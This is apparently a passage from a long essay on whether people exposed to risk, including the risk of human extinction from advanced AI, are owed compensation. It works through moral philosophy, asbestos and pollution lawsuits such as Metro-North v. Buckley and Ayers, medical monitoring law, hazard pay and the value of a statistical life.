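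This problem is worse for AI. Researchers can at least count cancers among people who received similar doses of radiation, but they have no record of other civilisations that built advanced AI. Later scientists might find that the systems of the 2020s could never have caused extinction, just as physicists found that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. If exposure to a risk were a harm in itself, that discovery would mean that billions of people had never suffered that harm.

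The case against counting risk as a harm therefore seems stronger. But people who escape unhurt may still be owed something. A homeowner whose house never burns down still owes the year's insurance premium, because the insurer carried the risk while it lasted. Jones could argue that she carried a risk for the hospital's research, and that the hospital still owes her even though she turned out to be healthy. But unlike the insurer, Jones has no contract, so she needs some other reason why the hospital couldn't use her this way without paying.

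### Distress and other costs of knowing

Being at risk can cause harm even if it is not itself a harm. In *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, Maheshwari (2021) rejects the claim that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being, but accepts that risk can have harmful consequences, such as psychological distress, though only in a narrow range of cases.

If the hospital tells Jones about the radiation, she may lie awake, pay for scans or decide not to have children. These are ordinary losses, and she suffers them even if she never falls ill. Nozick's argument from fear relies on such losses. They can justify compensating particular people, but the amounts would depend more on people's temperaments than on the danger they were in. An anxious patient with a tiny dose might receive far more than a calm one with a large dose.

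### Whether two payments count one loss twice

Treating exposure as a harm also gives the wrong totals when harms are added up. Bowen imagines two people, one with a 50% risk of an electric shock and the other with a 25% risk of the same shock. Suppose the shock does 100 units of harm, and being at risk does 50 units to the first person and 25 to the second. If both receive the shock, the first suffers 150 units of harm in total and the second 125. But they have suffered the same injury, and it is hard to believe that the first is worse off because the shock was more likely.

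Finkelstein's solution is that an injury absorbs the harm of having been at risk of it, so both totals come to 100. Bowen replies that the same shock would then make one person worse off by 50 and the other by 75. He also sees no good reason for an existing harm to vanish when a worse one occurs.

The same problem arises with money. Suppose a hospital exposes 1,000 patients to a 1 in 1,000 chance of an illness that does $1 million of damage, and that money can make up for the damage. If it pays each patient $1,000 at once and another $1 million to the one person it expects to fall ill, it spends $2 million on an expected loss of $1 million. Deducting the early payment from the later one saves only $1,000, because the other 999 patients keep their money. To pay at both times without paying double, the hospital would have to reduce both payments, for example to $500 for everyone and $500,000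 for the person who falls ill. That person would then receive only about half of what the illness cost.

McCarthy's theory avoids the duplication differently, by allowing someone who creates a risk to compensate the people exposed either with money now or with a guarantee of full damages if the risk harms them. The guarantee alone restores a person's prospects, so a patient who has one and stays healthy has already received what the hospital owed. Handfield and Pisciotta use this to explain how a theory about risk can fit a legal system that usually awards damages only for injuries.

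But the guarantee is worth little to Jones if she would be dying when it paid out, and nothing to anyone if the danger is human extinction or if the company would go bankrupt. In those cases, the only remaining option is to pay people immediately. Paying people in advance for a risk of extinction involves no double counting, because nobody could make the second payment. Double counting is a fair objection to charging an AI developer the full price of exposure and then full damages after a disaster that people survive, unless the two payments are for different things.

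### A wrong without a harm

Handfield and Pisciotta think the hospital may owe Jones compensation even if the radiation didn't harm her. McCarthy's theory needs only two claims, neither of which requires a loss: that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, and that whoever infringes a right should compensate the person who holds it. Doubts about probability also weaken this argument less, because we judge people's conduct by what they could reasonably have known. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger acts wrongly even if the bullet's position meant the gun was never going to fire.

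This view makes liability depend less on luck. If two hospitals are equally careless and only one hospital's patient gets cancer, that hospital pays all the damages under a rule that compensates only injuries, and the other pays nothing. Under McCarthy's theory, both can owe the same amount. The same would apply to two AI companies that took the same risk, if only one of them caused a disaster and people survived to claim compensation.

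Bowen suggests that imposing a risk can infringe a right even if it does no harm, because people have a right to be safe from harms that could easily have happened. He quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's image of a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. The ball may never fall, but a slight breath of wind would be enough to topple it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* describes the wrong as a form of domination, which fits the complaint that a few companies are deciding what dangers everyone else must live with. Placani goes further in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* and argues that some risks harm people as well as wrong them, but defends this only for risks that someone imposes intentionally on people who haven't agreed to them. Jones's accident wasn't intentional, so the argument doesn't cover it. AI developers are a harder case, because they know about the danger but don't intend it.

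In *Infliction of Precarity*, Al-Obaidi (2026) proposes letting people sue over some unjustified risks without waiting for a later injury. Al-Obaidi treats the threat to people's security and opportunities as an injury to their dignity. The person exposed has less reason to care whether this is called a harm or a wrong than whether it supports a claim, but the label may matter a great deal to a judge who has to find an injury.

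If Jones suffered a wrong but no loss, it isn't obvious that money is the right response, or how much would be enough. Full compensation in Nozick's sense would be zero, since she is already as well off as she would have been without the radiation. McCarthy proposes paying her the expected cost of the risk. Handfield and Pisciotta also mention the amount that would have persuaded her to accept the radiation beforehand. Both are reasonable prices for a risk, but it isn't clear that either makes up for ignoring her right to refuse it.

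Hayenhjelm argues in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* that wronging people sends them a message that their rights don't count for much, and that repairing the wrong requires an act that takes the message back. Hayenhjelm thinks an offer of money, goods or services can do this if it expresses real regret and an intention not to repeat the wrong. A bully who fully compensates his victim after every attack but keeps attacking has paid for the harm without repairing the wrong.

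The hospital could meet this standard fairly easily by admitting what happened, giving Jones regular scans and changing how it runs experiments. An AI developer would find it much harder. If it sends everyone a cheque while training a more dangerous system, its payment resembles the bully's. Hayenhjelm concludes that compensation of this kind can repair a wrong afterwards but cannot justify it in advance, because nobody can sincerely regret an act while still planning to do it. While the danger lasts, the people exposed have a stronger claim to have it stopped or reduced than to be paid for it.

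Payment has a more modest use when an activity is acceptable but spreads its dangers unevenly. Hayenhjelm's example is a nuclear power plant that everyone has agreed to build. The people living next to it bear more of the risk, and paying them makes the arrangement fairer without implying that building the plant was wrong. Extinction would threaten everyone at once, so payment would have less unevenness of risk to correct, although the profits from AI are spread very unevenly.

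### Everyone exposed, or only the victims

The question of whom to pay has mostly come up within *contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a rule only because of what it does to individuals, and may not add together the small complaints of many people. Killing one person to spare ten million slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because none of the ten million has a complaint as serious as that of the person who would die.

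Contractualists disagree about when to measure the complaints. *Ex ante* contractualists measure them before anyone knows who will be harmed, so a one-in-a-million chance of injury gives someone only a very small complaint. *Ex post* contractualists look ahead to the people who can be expected to suffer, and count each injury in full. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante version can explain why we owe people something for the risk, but not why we owe victims the full cost of their injuries.

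His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Ten million people live under such paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris from an aircraft. Debris hits Jeb, and he loses an arm. Endörfer assumes that $500,000 would fully compensate him. About ten people can be expected to suffer this injury, so compensating the victims would cost $5 million, the same as paying all ten million people 50 cents each. The table compares these schemes with two more generous ones.

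| Scheme | Each unhurt resident gets | Each injured resident gets | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone exposed | $0.50 | $0.50 | $5 million |
| Pay only the injured | $0 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Pay for both | $0.50 | $500,000.50 | $10 million |
| Double the payment for exposure | $1 | $1 | $10 million |

Before the accident, a person who cares only about the average outcome has no reason to prefer $500,000 for the injured over 50 cents for everyone. Under the ex ante version, Jeb therefore couldn't reasonably reject the 50 cents. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he has already been paid his 50 cents.

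Endörfer considers several replies. Others may have a duty to help Jeb anyway, but a duty to take him to hospital wouldn't cover a lifetime of lost income. If the duty did cover that, the ex post version could permit flying too, and the ex ante version would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. He argues that a large enough advance payment would win over people under the flight path who fear being left without help or dislike gambling. His example of $10,000 each comes to $100 billion for ten million people, but he thinks enough contributors could share the bill without much hardship. Paying for both exposure and injury doesn't help either, because a calculating resident would be just as happy with $1 and no damages.

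Endörfer's objection works because Jeb is still alive and somebody could easily give him the money. After extinction, Jeb would be dead and nobody could pay him, so the failure to pay would not be callous. The objection still applies to an AI disaster that leaves injured survivors.

Endörfer prefers the ex post version, which permits flying if the victims receive enough compensation. No payment makes up for death, however. If debris could kill people and a ban would impose no comparable loss on anyone, he would forbid the flights unless it became unlikely that anyone would die. With ten million people each facing an independent one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one death is above 99.99%, so the ban applies.

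This rule gives an odd result for extinction. If an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, there is a 99% chance that it kills no one, so no death is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense. Contractualists who follow him might then discount eight billion deaths for being unlikely, even though they refuse to discount ten foreseeable ones. Endörfer was writing about routine activities that produce a steady number of victims, and his rule needs some change to cover a single event that would affect everyone at once. The ban would apply if a long enough series of AI releases counted as one activity, because the accumulated risk would make deaths foreseeable.

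In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under. This gives people who were exposed but not hurt some complaint of their own. It also fits the view that victims should receive damages even if everyone received something for the risk.

When many people share a danger, the two schemes can also differ in cost. Suppose 100 households live below a dam that has a 1% chance of bursting and doing $100,000 of damage to each of them. Paying them all in advance costs $1,000 per household, or $100,000 in total. Paying only after a flood has the same expected cost, a 1% chance of a $10 million bill, if the dam's owner can pay in full. But an owner with only $2 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost falls to $20,000. This limit hardly matters for the flight path, because the accidents would happen one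 at a time over many years, and bad luck might bring 15 victims in all instead of ten.

Ferretti's *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* defends compensating everyone exposed to pollution through a levy that polluters pay in advance. Ferretti accepts that risk alone may not reduce anyone's welfare, and bases the case for compensation on people's prospects. Those who live with pollution are more likely to fall ill, and their property may lose value. The levy would improve their prospects without trying to restore an earlier level of welfare.

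Ferretti's approach doesn't require finding a hidden loss in someone who stays healthy, and it also helps when nobody can trace an illness to its cause. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a chemical that raises people's chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. It causes a third of the cancers in the exposed group, but no patient can show that theirs is one of them. If only proven victims were compensated, everyone might receive nothing, but a levy would still charge the polluter. Under Ferretti's approach, however, people who fall ill receive no more than their healthy neighbours, so it works better alongside damages than in place of them.

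### People who never learn of the danger

Most people exposed to AI risk are more like the sleeping housemate than a worried Jones. Suppose three people each face a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, which then doesn't happen: a farmer who has never heard of advanced AI, a newborn, and an enthusiast who knows the danger and is happy to take the risk.

None of them suffers distress, so Maheshwari's account gives them no claim based on harm. If frustrated preferences count, the farmer probably has a claim, since he would object if asked. The enthusiast has no claim, and neither does the newborn, who has no view about risk. Oberdiek's account also gives the newborn no claim. What it implies for the farmer is unclear, because a trap on one path leaves the other paths safe, while extinction would kill him whatever he chose. The risk leaves him no safe option, but it doesn't make any one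 option worse than the others.

Measured by expected welfare, all three have a claim, whatever they know or feel, but for different amounts. Leaving aside anything AI might add to their lives, a 1% risk reduces the life expectancy of a newborn with 80 years ahead by almost ten months, and that of someone with five years left by about 18 days. Payments based on this measure would go mainly to the young.

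If the wrong lies in imposing the risk, the farmer and the newborn have the same complaint as anyone else. Contractualists reach a similar answer, because they consider the reasons anyone in a given position would have, whether or not that person has thought of them. The enthusiast's case is less straightforward, because he can be glad of a risk without having agreed to it. Hayenhjelm gives the example of a voter who prefers one candidate for now but hasn't yet read about the other. Nobody may take away her vote and count that preference as her choice. The enthusiast could still waive his complaint, but a company couldn't treat his posts about AI as a waiver.

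Hayenhjelm asks whether a person who knew the facts would think an act of repair apologetic enough to deserve forgiveness. She doesn't require the victim to forgive, partly because victims don't always know that anyone has wronged them. By her test, a developer that had stopped endangering people could make amends to the farmer and the newborn even if neither ever understood what the money was for.

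## Suing over exposure without illness: the asbestos pipefitter

Jones's hospital is imaginary, but American courts have dealt with a real worker in much the same position. Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for Metro-North, a commuter railroad, and repaired steam pipes in the tunnels of Grand Central Terminal in New York. For three years from 1985, he spent about an hour of each working day around insulation made of asbestos, which causes cancer. The pipefitters came out so white with dust that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central". Metro-North knew about the asbestos by 1986 at the latest but didn't tell the pipefitters until a safety class in August 1987. It then gave Buckley a respirator, which slid down his face when he sweated.

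Buckley's regular check-ups found no sign of disease. After allowing for his 15 years of smoking, one of his expert witnesses put his added risk of dying from the asbestos at 1% to 5%, and another put it at 1% to 3%. His suit was a test case for up to 140 other workers. If all 141 faced the risk the first expert estimated, between one and seven of them would die from the asbestos.

Buckley sued under a federal law that lets railroad workers recover for an "injury" resulting from their employer's negligence. Metro-North admitted negligence, so the main question was whether a healthy man had an injury. He asked for damages for his fear of cancer and $34,200 for extra check-ups ($950 a year for 36 years), but not for payment for the risk itself.

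### Why the Supreme Court ruled against him

American law compensates people for negligently caused distress only in a few fixed categories. One covers people who suffer a "physical impact" or are in immediate danger of physical harm, such as a pedestrian narrowly missed by a car. In *Metro-North v. Buckley*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 1997, Buckley argued that three years of breathing asbestos was a physical impact. Justice Breyer, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that it wasn't, because the dust threatened only a disease that might appear much later.

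Breyer also gave practical reasons. Courts would struggle to tell serious fear from trivial fear. Workers had complained to supervisors and investigators, but Buckley had kept smoking against his doctors' advice and had stayed in the job when he could have transferred. Breyer questioned how a jury could decide whether someone was reasonably terrified by a rise in the risk of death from 23% to 28%. There were also many possible claimants. An estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and 43% of American children lived with a smoker. Breyer feared "unlimited and unpredictable liability", a flood of less important cases, and payments to healthy people that would leave less for those who later fell ill. He admitted that the Court did not know whether any of this would happen.

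The Court was more guarded about the check-ups. Breyer accepted that early detection could help people and that some state courts had made negligent companies pay for it. But those courts had suggested or imposed limits, such as a supervised fund to pay for the tests. Buckley seemed to want a lump sum whether or not insurance or an employer would cover the tests. The Court rejected that claim but left open whether a narrower one might succeed. Breyer pointed out that Buckley wanted $34,200 for tests, while one group of asbestos manufacturers had paid an average of about $12,500 to settle claims by people who were actually injured.

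That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Buckley was suing a railroad and paying him would have taken nothing from the manufacturers' victims. Breyer's better argument was that other exposed people could use the same rule to sue companies that were running short of money.

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that the distress claim failed, but only because Buckley had little objective evidence of severe distress. She would have allowed the claim for check-ups because she thought having to pay for tests that an unexposed person wouldn't need was itself an injury. She thought the fear of a flood of claims was overblown, since few people could show that their employer had negligently exposed them to a known hazard and substantially raised their risk of a deadly disease. In her view, an employer that provided the tests would owe nothing more. Breyer replied that it might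 still owe damages under ordinary tort rules, which ignore other sources of payment. Ginsburg found the majority opinion "enigmatic" and thought Buckley might still recover if he asked for the money in another form.

### The general rule and the ways around it

Buckley lost because negligence law requires harm, a rule much older than his case. According to *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022), a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. A driver who speeds past a pedestrian without hitting them has committed no tort. In 2008 Oregon's highest court applied this rule when it dismissed a smoker's claim against Philip Morris that cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer.

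Courts usually get around the rule by finding some other harm, and a physical symptom is often enough. In 2003 the US Supreme Court let railroad workers with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, recover damages for their fear of cancer. The Justice Department had opposed this in its *Norfolk v. Ayers* brief, pointing out that none of them had cancer or any symptom of it. Of two equally frightened pipefitters, therefore, only the one with scarred lungs can recover. Breyer had defended this sort of line in *Buckley*, writing that courts sort people into categories so that they do not have to test each claimant's sincerity.

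Some courts also award damages for a disease that hasn't appeared yet if it is more likely than not to appear. Buckley's 5% was far below that threshold. The *loss of a chance* doctrine comes closer to putting a price on risk. If a doctor's mistake cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 30%, and failing to recover does $1 million of damage, the doctor owes 10% of that, or $100,000. Courts developed the doctrine mainly for patients who had already got worse but couldn't prove that the doctor was to blame.

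### Paying for check-ups but not for risk

Paying for check-ups, which lawyers call *medical monitoring*, is the exception most relevant to healthy people. A leading case is *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1987. The township had run its landfill so badly that chemicals, four of them known to cause cancer, seeped into residents' wells. Some 339 residents sued. They had drunk the water for up to six years, then gone without running water for 20 months, hauling home the barrels of water that the township delivered, which weighed over 100 pounds each.

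The jury awarded them about $5.4 million for the disruption to their lives, $2.1 million for distress and $8.2 million (an average of about $24,000 each) for yearly medical examinations. The state's highest court struck out the money for distress because a New Jersey statute protects public bodies from such claims. It upheld the other two awards.

The residents also wanted damages for the added risk of disease, but the trial judge had kept that claim from the jury. Their toxicologist said that they had a higher chance of cancer, but that nobody could calculate how much higher because nobody knew how the chemicals interacted. The court accepted that the added risk was an injury under the statute, but refused to award damages for it because a jury would have had no way to set an amount.

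The court treated the check-ups differently because they had a price. Justice Stein borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a man, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend expensive tests, which find nothing wrong. Most people would expect the motorcyclist to pay for the tests. Similarly, a doctor might sensibly recommend yearly examinations for a child who had drunk the well water, even if the child's risk of cancer was only slightly above average. The court held that a polluter must pay for monitoring when expert evidence shows that it is reasonable and necessary, given the exposure, the chemicals, the seriousness of the disease and the value of catching it early.

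The court also addressed a problem of timing. If polluters pay only when someone falls ill, they may pay nothing, because a patient whose cancer appears 20 years later will struggle to prove what caused it. Making polluters pay for check-ups while the evidence is fresh gives them more reason to be careful. The court promised that residents who later fell ill could still sue, but they would face the same difficulty in proving the cause.

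Under *Ayers*, a healthy person can therefore recover the cost of tests to find out whether the harm has begun, but nothing for having been in danger. If no useful test exists, the person recovers nothing.

### Two British asbestos rulings

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, came closer to treating risk as damage in *Barker v Corus* (2006). Barker had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He had been exposed to asbestos while working for two companies and again while self-employed, and there was no scientific way to show which exposure had caused the cancer. In an earlier case the court had allowed such victims to sue any employer that had materially increased their risk. In *Barker* it held that each employer owed only a share of the damages, in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the damage was the creation of the risk. Lady Hale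 agreed that the damages should be divided but thought the damage was the disease.

Even on Lord Hoffmann's account, nobody could sue before developing mesothelioma. *Barker* made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created, so if one employer had gone bankrupt, the victim lost that employer's share. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, allowing a victim to recover the whole sum from any one responsible employer.

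The claimants in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007) were not ill. They had pleural plaques, patches of thickening on the lining of the lungs that show a person has inhaled asbestos. The plaques almost never cause symptoms and don't turn into cancer. The claimants argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and their anxiety together amounted to an injury, even if none did separately. The House of Lords rejected this argument. One man had developed clinical depression after learning about his plaques, but he lost too, because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that reaction. Scotland later passed a law that made plaques grounds for damages.

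After *Rothwell*, an English worker with visible changes in his body was in no better position than Buckley. The two British rulings are consistent, but it is odd that risk can determine how much a company owes a dying man when a healthy man gets no compensation for being put at risk.

### American law on monitoring since Buckley

American states disagree about whether uninjured people can sue for medical monitoring. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, cite a count by two other lawyers in which 28 states reject such claims and 14 jurisdictions allow them in some form. By another count, 19 states reject them, while 16 states and the District of Columbia allow them. Schwartz and Appel work for a law firm that defends companies, and they oppose these claims, but the recent court decisions they list support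 their position. The highest courts of Illinois, New Hampshire and Delaware all refused to allow such claims between 2020 and 2023.

The New Hampshire case concerned a factory's release of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. NHPR's *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins* (2023) reported that people in the state without a present injury could not claim the cost of medical tests, even if their risk of disease had risen. Legislators had passed a bill in 2020 to allow such claims, but the governor vetoed it (Insurance Journal, 2023).

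Neighbouring Vermont, by contrast, created a right to monitoring by statute. This followed a $34 million settlement over PFAS in the state, including $6 million for monitoring, according to Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring*. A bill in Congress, summarised in Congress.wiki's *PFAS Accountability Act of 2025*, would let people with significant PFAS exposure sue for monitoring in federal court, and would presume significant exposure in anyone with measurable PFAS in their body. MG+M's *Key Trends in PFAS Regulation and Litigation for 2026* described the huge federal litigation over PFAS in firefighting foam as on hold, with the first personal injury trials postponed.

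The largest recent change came from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. It publishes the *Restatement of Torts*, a guide to the law that courts often follow but don't have to. In 2020 the drafters proposed letting uninjured people recover monitoring costs, and members fought over the wording for years. A motion to replace the rule failed in May 2024, according to the institute's *Daily Update* (2024), and the members approved the draft. They gave the whole volume final approval a year later, according to the institute's *Torts* (2025).

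The 2023 version of the rule required wrongful conduct that significantly increased someone's risk of serious bodily harm. It also required tests that made early detection and treatment possible and beneficial, and that went beyond what doctors would normally recommend. The drafters gave a rise in cancer risk from 0.8% to 2% as an example of a significant increase. Schwartz and Appel object that the drafters combined parts of several states' laws into a rule that matches no state's law. That criticism is fair, since a restatement is supposed to describe existing law, but it doesn't show that the rule is a bad one.

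### Negligence without harm

Adar and Perry want courts to stop requiring harm, so that anyone could sue over a risk that was both foreseeable and unreasonable. They do not argue that risk is itself a kind of harm, a view they find "highly dubious".

They first argue that the law is inconsistent. Metro-North owes Buckley a duty to take reasonable care, and it breaches that duty when it sends him into the dust unprotected. If the breach already wrongs him, it is strange that he has no remedy until he falls ill, which may happen decades later or never. They also argue that it is unfair to leave a wronged person with nothing to do but hope, and inefficient to wait for injuries before deterring dangerous conduct when a court could act sooner.

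The charge of inconsistency is weaker than the other two. A legal system can treat an act as wrong and still leave the response to someone other than the person endangered. Speeding past a pedestrian isn't a tort, but the police can fine the driver. The charge is stronger where no regulator is doing its job. New York's labour department cited Metro-North for asbestos violations in 1986, but Buckley worked without a respirator until the following year.

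Whether Adar and Perry's proposal would produce the flood of lawsuits and the empty funds that Breyer feared depends on the remedy. They suggest several, including court orders to stop the conduct, token damages, punitive damages, surrender of the company's gains, and damages based on the size of the risk.

Damages based on risk do raise Breyer's problem. If a death is valued at $5 million, Buckley's added risk of 1% to 5% is worth $50,000 to $250,000, which is more than he asked for. If even a tenth of the 21 million Americans exposed to asbestos at work could claim the lower figure, the total would be $105 billion. Most of that would go to people who never fell ill, and the companies might have little left for those who did. Even if the money lasted, an average payment would be far too little for a dying worker, as 50 cents was for Endörfer's farmer.

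A court order has neither defect. In 1986, one pipefitter could have obtained an order for working respirators, which would have protected all the others and taken no money from anyone with cancer. Making a company surrender its gains also limits what it owes. If Metro-North had saved $200,000 by neglecting safety, it would owe $200,000 in total, whether one worker sued or 141 did. Breyer's worries are therefore strong reasons not to pay each person for risk, but much weaker reasons not to stop the risk. An order would not have helped Buckley, though, because his exposure had ended by the time he sued.

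### What these rules offer people exposed to AI risk

The obstacle to suing an AI developer over the risk of extinction would be the evidence, not the size of the risk. The forecasters' figure of roughly 3% this century falls within the range that Buckley's experts gave, and the *Restatement*'s drafters thought a smaller increase was enough. But the evidence for extinction risk is closer to the testimony of the toxicologist in *Ayers*, who was sure that the risk had risen but could not say by how much. The New Jersey court would not award damages for an unquantified risk, and its reasoning applies more strongly to AI, since many people doubt that the risk exists at all.

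A claim for fear would probably fail as well. People who lie awake worrying about AI have suffered no physical impact and are in no immediate danger of one. The passengers in Häggström's taxi would have a stronger claim, because they came close to a crash. So would airline passengers whose plane nearly crashed because an AI system interfered with its controls.

Medical monitoring claims fail because no medical test can give a person early warning of extinction. The 2023 draft didn't exclude AI by definition, since it did not require exposure to a toxic substance. But a comment in the draft suggested that courts might excuse a defendant who had endangered a vast number of people if the liability would be virtually unlimited, which would give a developer that endangered everyone alive a better defence than a factory that endangered one town.

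The claimant would also have to prove negligence. Metro-North admitted negligence, but an AI developer would argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the benefits justified the remaining risk. Adar and Perry's proposal wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it covers only unreasonable risks. A judge would still have to decide whether building advanced AI was reasonable, which is what the public dispute is about.

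If a claimant did prove it, Breyer's worry about scarce funds would apply to a disaster with survivors but not to extinction, which would leave no later victims to compensate. There would also be far more claimants than he imagined. If a death is valued at $5 million, even a 0.1% risk comes to $5,000 in damages per person, or $40 trillion for eight billion people. No developer could pay that, so requiring these damages would in effect be a ban. A court could instead order particular precautions, and a single claimant would be enough to seek that order.

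*Barker* might help after a disaster with survivors. If several companies had released similar systems and nobody could tell which one had caused the deaths, a court could extend the ruling beyond asbestos and divide the damages according to the risk each company had created. Victims would then lose the share owed by any bankrupt company, unless legislators intervened as Parliament did.

Monitoring may have a closer counterpart in independent testing of AI systems at the developers' expense, though this is an inference from the pollution cases. *Ayers* separates the price of a risk, which may be impossible to calculate, from the cost of looking for early signs of harm, which can be calculated. People who disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10% could still agree that outsiders should test a new model for dangerous abilities and that the company creating the risk should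 pay.

Courts have also worked out how to arrange such payments. After a plane evacuating Vietnamese orphans crashed in 1975, a judge ordered the manufacturer, Lockheed, to put $450,000 into a fund for examining the 149 children in the case. Lockheed could dispute individual payments but could not refuse to fund the examinations. A similar fund for AI testing would give testers more independence than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review.

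The comparison fails in two ways. First, medical monitoring examines the people in danger, whereas AI testing examines the source of the danger, as an inspection of the landfill would. Second, a patient whose scan shows a tumour can go to a surgeon, but members of the public who learned that a model was dangerous could do little about it themselves. The tests would protect them only if a regulator or a court could stop the developer from using the model.

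## Hazard pay and the price of a risk of death

American courts have mostly refused to put a price on exposure to danger, but employers routinely do so through *hazard pay*, which is extra pay for accepting danger. If a roofer earns $2,000 a year more than an equally skilled carpenter who works on the ground, the roofer keeps the money whether or not they ever fall.

The Scottish economist Adam Smith explained in 1776 how such pay can arise without anyone ordering it. In *Of Wages and Profit in the Different Employments of Labour and Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, he argued that workers would crowd into any job that was clearly better than others nearby and leave any that was clearly worse, until the advantages evened out. Employers offering dangerous work must therefore pay more or go short of workers. Smith added that this happens only where people are free to choose and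 change their occupation.

But danger doesn't always raise wages. In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, the first part of the same chapter, Smith explains that pay varies with the hardship and dirtiness of the work. But he thought that people don't much mind hazards they expect to escape through courage and skill. He found high wages in trades known to be unhealthy, where courage doesn't help, as it wouldn't help against human extinction.

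### From wages to the value of a life

Economists now measure these premiums by comparing workers with similar education, experience and duties whose jobs have different death rates. Suppose workers earn $1,000 more a year for an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Employers would pay 10,000 such workers an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of those workers would die each year. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the money people trade against a small risk of death, divided by that risk. Here it is $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

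Kniesner and Viscusi (2019), in *The value of a statistical life*, call the VSL a "local tradeoff rate", meaning that it prices small changes in people's current risk of death. A VSL of $10 million therefore doesn't mean that any of the workers would die for that sum, just as someone who would sell half a litre of blood for $50 would not sell all five litres for $500.

Kniesner and Viscusi put the American VSL at around $10 million in 2017 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, gives $14.2 million for 2025. The department's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen since with prices and real incomes. Some writers on remote catastrophes, such as the judge Richard Posner, have used far lower values.

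The VSL also rises with income. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated that a 10% rise in income goes with a rise of about 5% to 6% in the VSL. If that relationship holds across large gaps in income and the average American's VSL is $10 million, someone with a tenth of the average American's income would have a VSL of about $2.5 million to $3.2 million.

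An AI developer that paid people according to their own VSLs would therefore pay a poor farmer about a quarter to a third as much as an American for the same chance of death. The payment would be a larger share of the farmer's income, but it is hard to see why endangering the farmer should cost less. The Department of Transportation avoids this problem within the United States by using a single VSL for rich and poor travellers, and an equal payment to everyone would avoid it worldwide.

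### Danger pay in the US military

The US military explicitly pays troops for exposure to danger. Since 1 October 2026, it has paid monthly rates of $450 for hostile fire pay and $275 for imminent danger pay, according to MyNavy Career Center's *Pay and Personnel Information Bulletin 26-26* (2026). Both rates had been $225 since 2002. *Pentagon Raises Hostile Fire and Imminent Danger Pay for First Time* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted the rates to distinguish serving where danger is possible from facing hostile fire. The increase came in the seventh month of a conflict with Iran, as Seck (2026) reported in *Troops get first increase in 24 years for hostile fire, danger pays*.

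Under the U.S. Code's *Pay and Allowances of the Uniformed Services*, service members receive imminent danger pay for serving in a foreign area that officials have designated as dangerous, even if they are never hurt or afraid. They get $9.16 for each day there, up to a monthly limit. One day under hostile fire can earn the full monthly hostile fire payment of $450, but nobody can draw both payments for the same period. Officers and enlisted members receive the same rates. Officials can also backdate a designation. When they added areas in the Gulf region in 2026, they paid people from 28 February, according to MyNavy HR's *MPA 05 26* (2026).

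These rules avoid much of what troubled the judges in Buckley's case, because officials decide which places are dangerous and nobody has to assess each person's fear or calculate their risk. The pay also comes on top of medical care and death benefits, so the military already follows the combined rule that Rabinowitz thought fairest. A similar scheme for AI would be simpler in one respect, because it would cover the whole world and officials would not have to choose which places qualify.

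The weakness of military danger pay is its amount. At a VSL of $14.2 million, $275 a month compensates for a risk of death of about 1 in 52,000 a month, or 1 in 4,300 a year, but people receive the same amount whether the true danger is half that or ten times as much. Congress limits the rates, and the Pentagon left them unchanged for 24 years while inflation reduced their value. When the military raised danger pay in 2026, it also cut a separate hardship payment from $150 to $100 a month, so someone who receives both still gets $375 in total. A government or an AI company that set its own price for endangering the public could likewise pay much less than people would have demanded.

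### What an AI company's employee has accepted

Hazard pay seems fair when workers know about the danger, could have taken a decent and safer job, and have each personally agreed to the risk. Smith's argument depends on the first two conditions, because workers won't demand extra pay for a danger they haven't heard of, and can't force wages up if they have no other job to take. Buckley's wages could hardly have included a premium for asbestos that Metro-North hadn't told him about.

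Whether someone agreed to a risk matters separately from how much they are paid for it. A conscript might receive the same $450 a month as a volunteer for facing the same enemy fire, but the conscript never agreed to the exchange. The money makes the conscript's treatment less unfair, but it doesn't make it voluntary.

A researcher at an AI laboratory meets all these conditions fairly well. The researcher knows as much about the danger as almost anyone, could find other good work, and signed a contract. A bus driver in the same city had no say in the risk and isn't paid by the laboratory. Both would die in an extinction, but the researcher chose to help create the danger and share in the profits, and so has a weaker complaint. The researcher's consent doesn't cover anyone else, including the researcher's own children.

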